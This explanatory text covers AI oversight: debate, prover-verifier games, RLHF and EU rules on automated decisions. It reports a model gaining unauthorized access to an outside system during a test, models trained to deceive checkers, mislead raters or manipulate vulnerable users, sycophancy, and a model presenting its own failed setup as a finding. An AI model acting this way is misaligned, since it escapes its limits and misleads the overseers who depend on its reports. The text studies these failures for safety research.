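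A more serious incident took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a security test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 records of the model's activity but missed the relevant ones. The company found them in August, while preparing records for the outside evaluator METR.

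Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A person reading one record a minute would need about 4,000 working years to finish. An initial scan for signs of internet access reduced the number to 9.2 million. Those would still take a person 77 working years, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the January incident and three that Anthropic already knew about, but nothing else as serious.

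Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it disclosed the false tip on 9 October. It said access would stay off until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The restriction protects outsiders even when nobody is reading the logs.

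## AI systems that help people judge other AI systems

When Claude searched Anthropic's records for security incidents, a person could have judged any single record. Supervision is harder when people can neither produce an answer nor tell whether it is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) rank tasks by how people can teach them to a machine. People can label photographs, so a model can learn to do it by imitating them. They can't show a robot with unfamiliar joints how to do a backflip, but they can see whether it did one. For some tasks they can do neither, and a bad answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

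A second AI system could point out a flaw in the first system's work, but its criticism might be wrong too. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems that are more skilled or produce more work than they do. Most of these methods use AI to help people judge that work.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

In the debate that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI models each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Each model is trained only to win. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

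Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument, which the debaters choose by attacking each other's weakest points.

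Counting prime numbers is a more exact example. Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, but there are 18. The judge doesn't know the correct count. In each round, Alice has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
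| 0–63 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 49 |

The judge only has to confirm that each pair of halves adds up and decide whether 49 is prime. Alice loses because 49 is 7 × 7. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have found a wrong half to challenge. The same game would take 40 rounds to settle a dispute over the number of primes up to a trillion.

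Irving and colleagues give a general theorem for judges whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge, working alone, can answer only fairly easy questions. With a long enough debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with memory that stays within the same kind of limit, however long the computer takes. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE, and it includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

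### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a judge who never gets the last step wrong and debaters who play perfectly. Bob can find the false half only if he knows the true counts, and computing them may take an enormous amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side in the original scheme may need exponentially many steps. It presents new versions in which the honest side can win with far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

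Outside mathematics, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as something to test. Their first test used programs instead of people. The judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels. But neither debater could lie about a pixel's color.

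Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how the claim could fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater presents an argument of 1,000 steps that leads to a false conclusion. One step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The opponent can't use the halving method because both halves look fine, and a random guess finds the mistake one time in a thousand. An honest debater who insists that there must be an error somewhere sounds just like a dishonest one objecting to a sound argument. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and others proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the problem.

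### Debates with human judges

Debate's early successes came on questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used AI debaters and compared the results with those of judges who had no help. That study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were far weaker than current ones.

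In both studies, the judge could see which quotations really came from the story. This gave the judge evidence to rely on, like the number 49 in the example. Results have been weaker on tasks without a hidden text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

The newest trial also has no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between two statements,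 read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Study | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |

In the trial by Carro and colleagues, people who questioned a single adviser went from 51 to 49 percent correct, so the adviser did not help them. The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group's final score of 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. With about a hundred people in each experiment, that score could be off by ten points either way. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, so some of its rise may just be a drift back towards 50 percent.

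Two other results are more useful in practice. When the researchers combined several people's answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. People were also right more often when they were confident. Across the experiments in which people judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 75 percent of those given a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100. An organization could accept only these confident judgments, but it would then have no answer for 72 percent of the cases.

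### Debates with AI judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a model's training, so companies would like weaker AI models to do it. Carro and colleagues tested this with the same questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent, which was almost certainly not chance. The larger models already answered most of the questions correctly without a debate, so debate could correct only a few of their answers and could make many more wrong.

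Using a panel of AI judges helped only if the judges were different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6 percent of the time. In mixed panels, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 27.8 percent of the time.

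Skilled debaters may also learn to win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this by varying only the style of reasoning that debaters use to connect the same facts, citations and conclusions, so a change in the verdict would show that the judge is not deciding on the evidence.

Results from training models with debate are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to score a stronger model's answers. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training with a weaker AI judge made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to trick the judge. They also credit Kenton and others with the first evidence that training by debate leads to less cheating than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

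### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model wrote solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. The training had three steps:

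1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The large model learned two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeated.

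People then checked the solutions, with less than a minute for each. As the model's training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the model on human judgments. But when the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in checking them.

The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this shortfall by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weaker checker can verify, without changing the answer. Similarly, people and AI systems began to rewrite the Riemann proof after Lean had accepted it.

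People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so a company that uses this method also trains a model to deceive its checkers. The first step requires problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where people most need help.

### Training models on human approval

Most companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This can reward a model for seeming right, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Their models answered questions about long texts and wrote short programs, and people had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each result was correct.

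After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that people had time to run.

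This is close to the opposite of Kirchner's result, and the difference seems to come from the reward. Kirchner's helpful model got no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing, whereas a model rewarded through ratings can be rewarded for anything the rater believes.

In 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code from Wen's study and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. They did not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

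*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already demonstrated that incentive. In simulated conversations, models trained on users' ratings learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to influence, even when these were only 2 percent of users, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who read a small sample of the conversations could easily miss the manipulation. A milder problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

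### Judging work that has no clear test

Unlike a mathematics problem, a research proposal has no answer to look up, so someone has to judge whether it is worth months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

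Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only about 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only judgments they felt strongly about. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference for 77 percent of these pairs.

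The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models had improved greatly at other work since August, so greater general ability does not seem to improve this kind of judgment.

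The test may underrate both the researchers and the models. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models could not search the web. A larger problem is that the test measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. But a company that wants AI to choose its safety research would need evidence that the AI chooses well, and these results don't provide it.

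Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has looked at models' judgment of their own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's normal work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Its report was readable and the numbers were real, so a supervisor would have had to examine the setup to see the mistake.

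The second round, in November, tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. They may favor their own style, or they may be unable to identify what makes the human work better. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on a model to approve its own work.

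Using more capable models as judges may not reduce their bias towards their own work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased in this way and were sometimes more biased.

### Who checks the checker?

If an AI system checks another's work, someone also has to check the system doing the checking. Whether this chain of checks ever ends depends on why people needed help judging the work.

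If the problem is that there is too much for people to check, a person can judge a sample of the checker's decisions or plant errors for it to find, as an insurer could do with its doctors. Anthropic's search of its records included an accidental test of this kind, in which Claude found all three incidents that the company already knew about. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that finds only 37 percent of incidents would still find all three about one time in twenty. If Claude had found all of 60 planted incidents, Anthropic could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of incidents, at least of those similar to the planted ones.

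If the output is too complex for a person to judge, sampling does not help, because the person can't judge the sample either. The checks then have to get easier at each stage until one is simple enough for a person or a small, trusted program to carry out, as in the prime-counting game or Lean's kernel. Otherwise, the output has to be tested against observations, as GPT-4's descriptions of neurons were tested against the neurons' real responses.

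Some researchers hope to build a chain in which people check a weak model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on. Even if each of five links worked 90 percent of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work only 59 percent of the time. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied such chains in 2025 using four games, including debate, between an overseer and a stronger system. When the gap in ability was equivalent to the stronger side winning about ten out of eleven chess games, oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate and at most 14 percent in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that all these success rates fell as the overseen system got stronger.

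A chain of checkers is also weaker if its members make the same mistakes, as the panels of identical judges did. A company can use a checker from another developer, though models that learned from similar text may still share some errors. It can also keep one checker out of training. Approval from a checker used to reward a model in training is weaker evidence of good work, because the model may have learned to satisfy that checker without doing the work well.

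Research proposals meet almost none of these conditions. They can't be reduced to one small question, experts disagree about them, and planted errors would only test for faults that are already known. A company could carry out both proposals in some of the pairs and compare the results a year later. This would be expensive, and luck would decide some of the comparisons, but it would test the researchers' judgment as well as the models'.

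## European law on understanding and overruling automated decisions

Two European Union laws make parts of human oversight compulsory. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights when a machine makes an important decision about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems that make such decisions. It bans nine practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as scoring borrowers, sorting job applications and grading exams.

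### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. The *deployer* is the organization that uses it, such as a bank. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must then be able to:

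- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, given the tools and methods available;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They also concern what the system makes possible for an overseer, so a provider can comply even if a particular overseer never understands a particular output.

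Deployers choose who oversees an AI system. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, although "support" could cover it. Cigna's doctors lacked time, though they had the training and presumably the authority.

One rule does require people to check the output of systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition on camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum. The second check adds little if both people misjudge the same faces.

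### When the duties start, and who tests the overseer

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

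They also softened a related duty to train staff. Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI, but the law now states that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

Article 14 mentions awareness of automation bias but does not require anyone to test overseers for it, though a technical standard might. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write these standards, and once the EU's Official Journal lists one, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

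The table of contents that DIN published lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. These are the right subjects because supervision failed in these areas at Three Mile Island and Knight Capital. But the document is a draft, and companies will be free to comply in other ways.

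Outsiders have trouble following this work. The draft standard costs at least €105.20, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the oversight duties. It has already drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under this draft, human involvement makes no difference to the classification. A bank therefore can't take its credit model out of the high-risk category by having a clerk confirm each score.

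### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

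A company might try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature to automated decisions. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token review does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Batches of signatures like Cigna's would probably fail that test.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued instead that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. If its argument were right, she could have learned very little from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

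The Court rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because loan officers who study every file will often agree with a good score. A better test would be to give officers the same files with and without the scores and count how many decisions change.

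### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit was good. The Austrian data protection authority and a court decided that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the city office responsible for enforcement thought the agency had already done enough. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 entitles people to receive.

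The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she needs to understand the explanation to contest the decision. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. It also held that a company is not excused from explaining a calculation because it is complicated.

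An expert could still use a formula to check whether the agency had calculated the score correctly, and the Court's treatment of trade secrets could allow this. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when business secrets were at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

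This is a sensible division of labor, because the applicant gets a short explanation and an official can check whether it is true. But the official sees the material only after a dispute, so if the applicant accepts a false explanation, no official will check it.

These rules could still change. The Commission has proposed a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR, and Kowalski reports that the European Parliament was still considering it in August 2026.

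### What Article 86 adds

Article 22 does not apply when a loan officer actually weighs a score against other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation in that case too (European Commission, *Article 86*).

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones, including scores that others rely on heavily | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, even if a person decides |
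| Who explains | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The deployer, such as the bank |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest the decision | Yes, where the decision rests on a contract or consent | None in the article itself |

BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. However, the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, expects its practical effect to be limited. Its effect may be especially limited in consumer lending, because a 2023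 directive on consumer credit also gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The omnibus did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027.

### A credit model with 400 inputs

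Suppose a bank's model turns 400 facts about each applicant into a score, and the bank automatically refuses anyone who scores below 600. One applicant gets 580. The model adds up the results of thousands of small decision trees, so nobody can explain in human terms how the 400 facts together produced that score. The bank and the model's provider could still meet most of their legal duties with short answers.

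| Duty | An answer that would probably do |
|---|---|
| Explain the result (GDPR, Article 15) | "Your two missed payments counted most. Without them, your score would have been 615." |
| Let the applicant contest it (GDPR, Article 22) | An officer who can look at her payslips and approve the loan |
| Make the model's limits clear (AI Act, Article 14) | Test results that show, for example, more errors for people with less than a year of credit history |
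| Make the output interpretable (Article 14) | "About 8 percent of borrowers with a score of 620 fail to repay." |
| Allow people to override and stop it (Article 14) | A button, and a procedure for handling applications by hand |

The bank can produce the first answer by running the model again without the missed payments. The result is accurate even if no one understands the model, and it helps the applicant if the data are wrong, because someone who has never missed a payment would know at once what to dispute. If each of the 400 facts has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 98 percent of files will contain at least one error.

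But such an answer is far from complete. There are 79,800 ways to pick two of the 400 facts, and many of those pairs, if changed, might also lift her above 600. The bank could truthfully mention her income and leave out her postcode. An explanation based on a simplified copy of the model could cover more of the inputs, but Rudin's objection to such copies applies here too. A copy that sometimes disagrees with the original hardly fits the Court's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

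The duty to make the output interpretable can be read in two ways. It may mean knowing how often people with a given score fail to repay, which the bank can look up in its records for scores of 600 or more and roughly estimate for 580. Or it may mean knowing why this applicant scored 580 and not 610, with every interaction between the inputs accounted for, which nobody can do. The first reading seems more likely because Article 14 refers to the tools and methods available.

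Even on that reading, the officer has little basis for deciding when to overrule the model, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a small random share of applicants who score below 600. That would cost money, but it would give the bank the repayment records it needs for scores like 580. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this, although an officer could learn more from the results than from a lecture on automation bias.

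### Does the law demand the impossible?

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Critics can fairly ask how companies can explain such decisions, or how anyone can oversee them effectively. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert warns that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached them. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. Green made a similar objection to policies for government algorithms.

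The objection is stronger for language models than for credit scores. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, and an applicant moves up ten places when one word in her résumé is replaced with a synonym. The employer can report this but may be unable to name a principle that explains it, in which case it could not comply with a law that requires one.

Supporters of the law can reply that nobody has to use that model. Article 14 is a condition for putting a system on the market, so if one design can't meet it, the provider has to choose another. The bank could use 20 inputs instead of 400. It could also keep the larger model but train it so that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else is equal. Officers could then treat any case that broke this rule as a fault, without understanding the rest of the model.

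Such limits can make a model less accurate. If a simpler model wrongly refused 6 percent of reliable borrowers instead of 5 percent, it would turn away another 1,000 out of every 100,000 of them. Rudin and her critics disagree about how often readable models are less accurate, but her case is strongest for data like a bank's, which consist of meaningful facts. Supporters of the limits therefore have the better argument for lending. Their argument is less convincing for medical images, where a less accurate model could miss cancers.

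Even apart from the delay, the AI Act will put little pressure on designers for some time. A high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and its provider can keep selling the same model. The only exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls the exemption a structural gap in the law. It gives private lenders a reason to introduce their models before the deadline and then avoid improving them. The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems, so a lender that fully automates its refusals must already be able to explain them.
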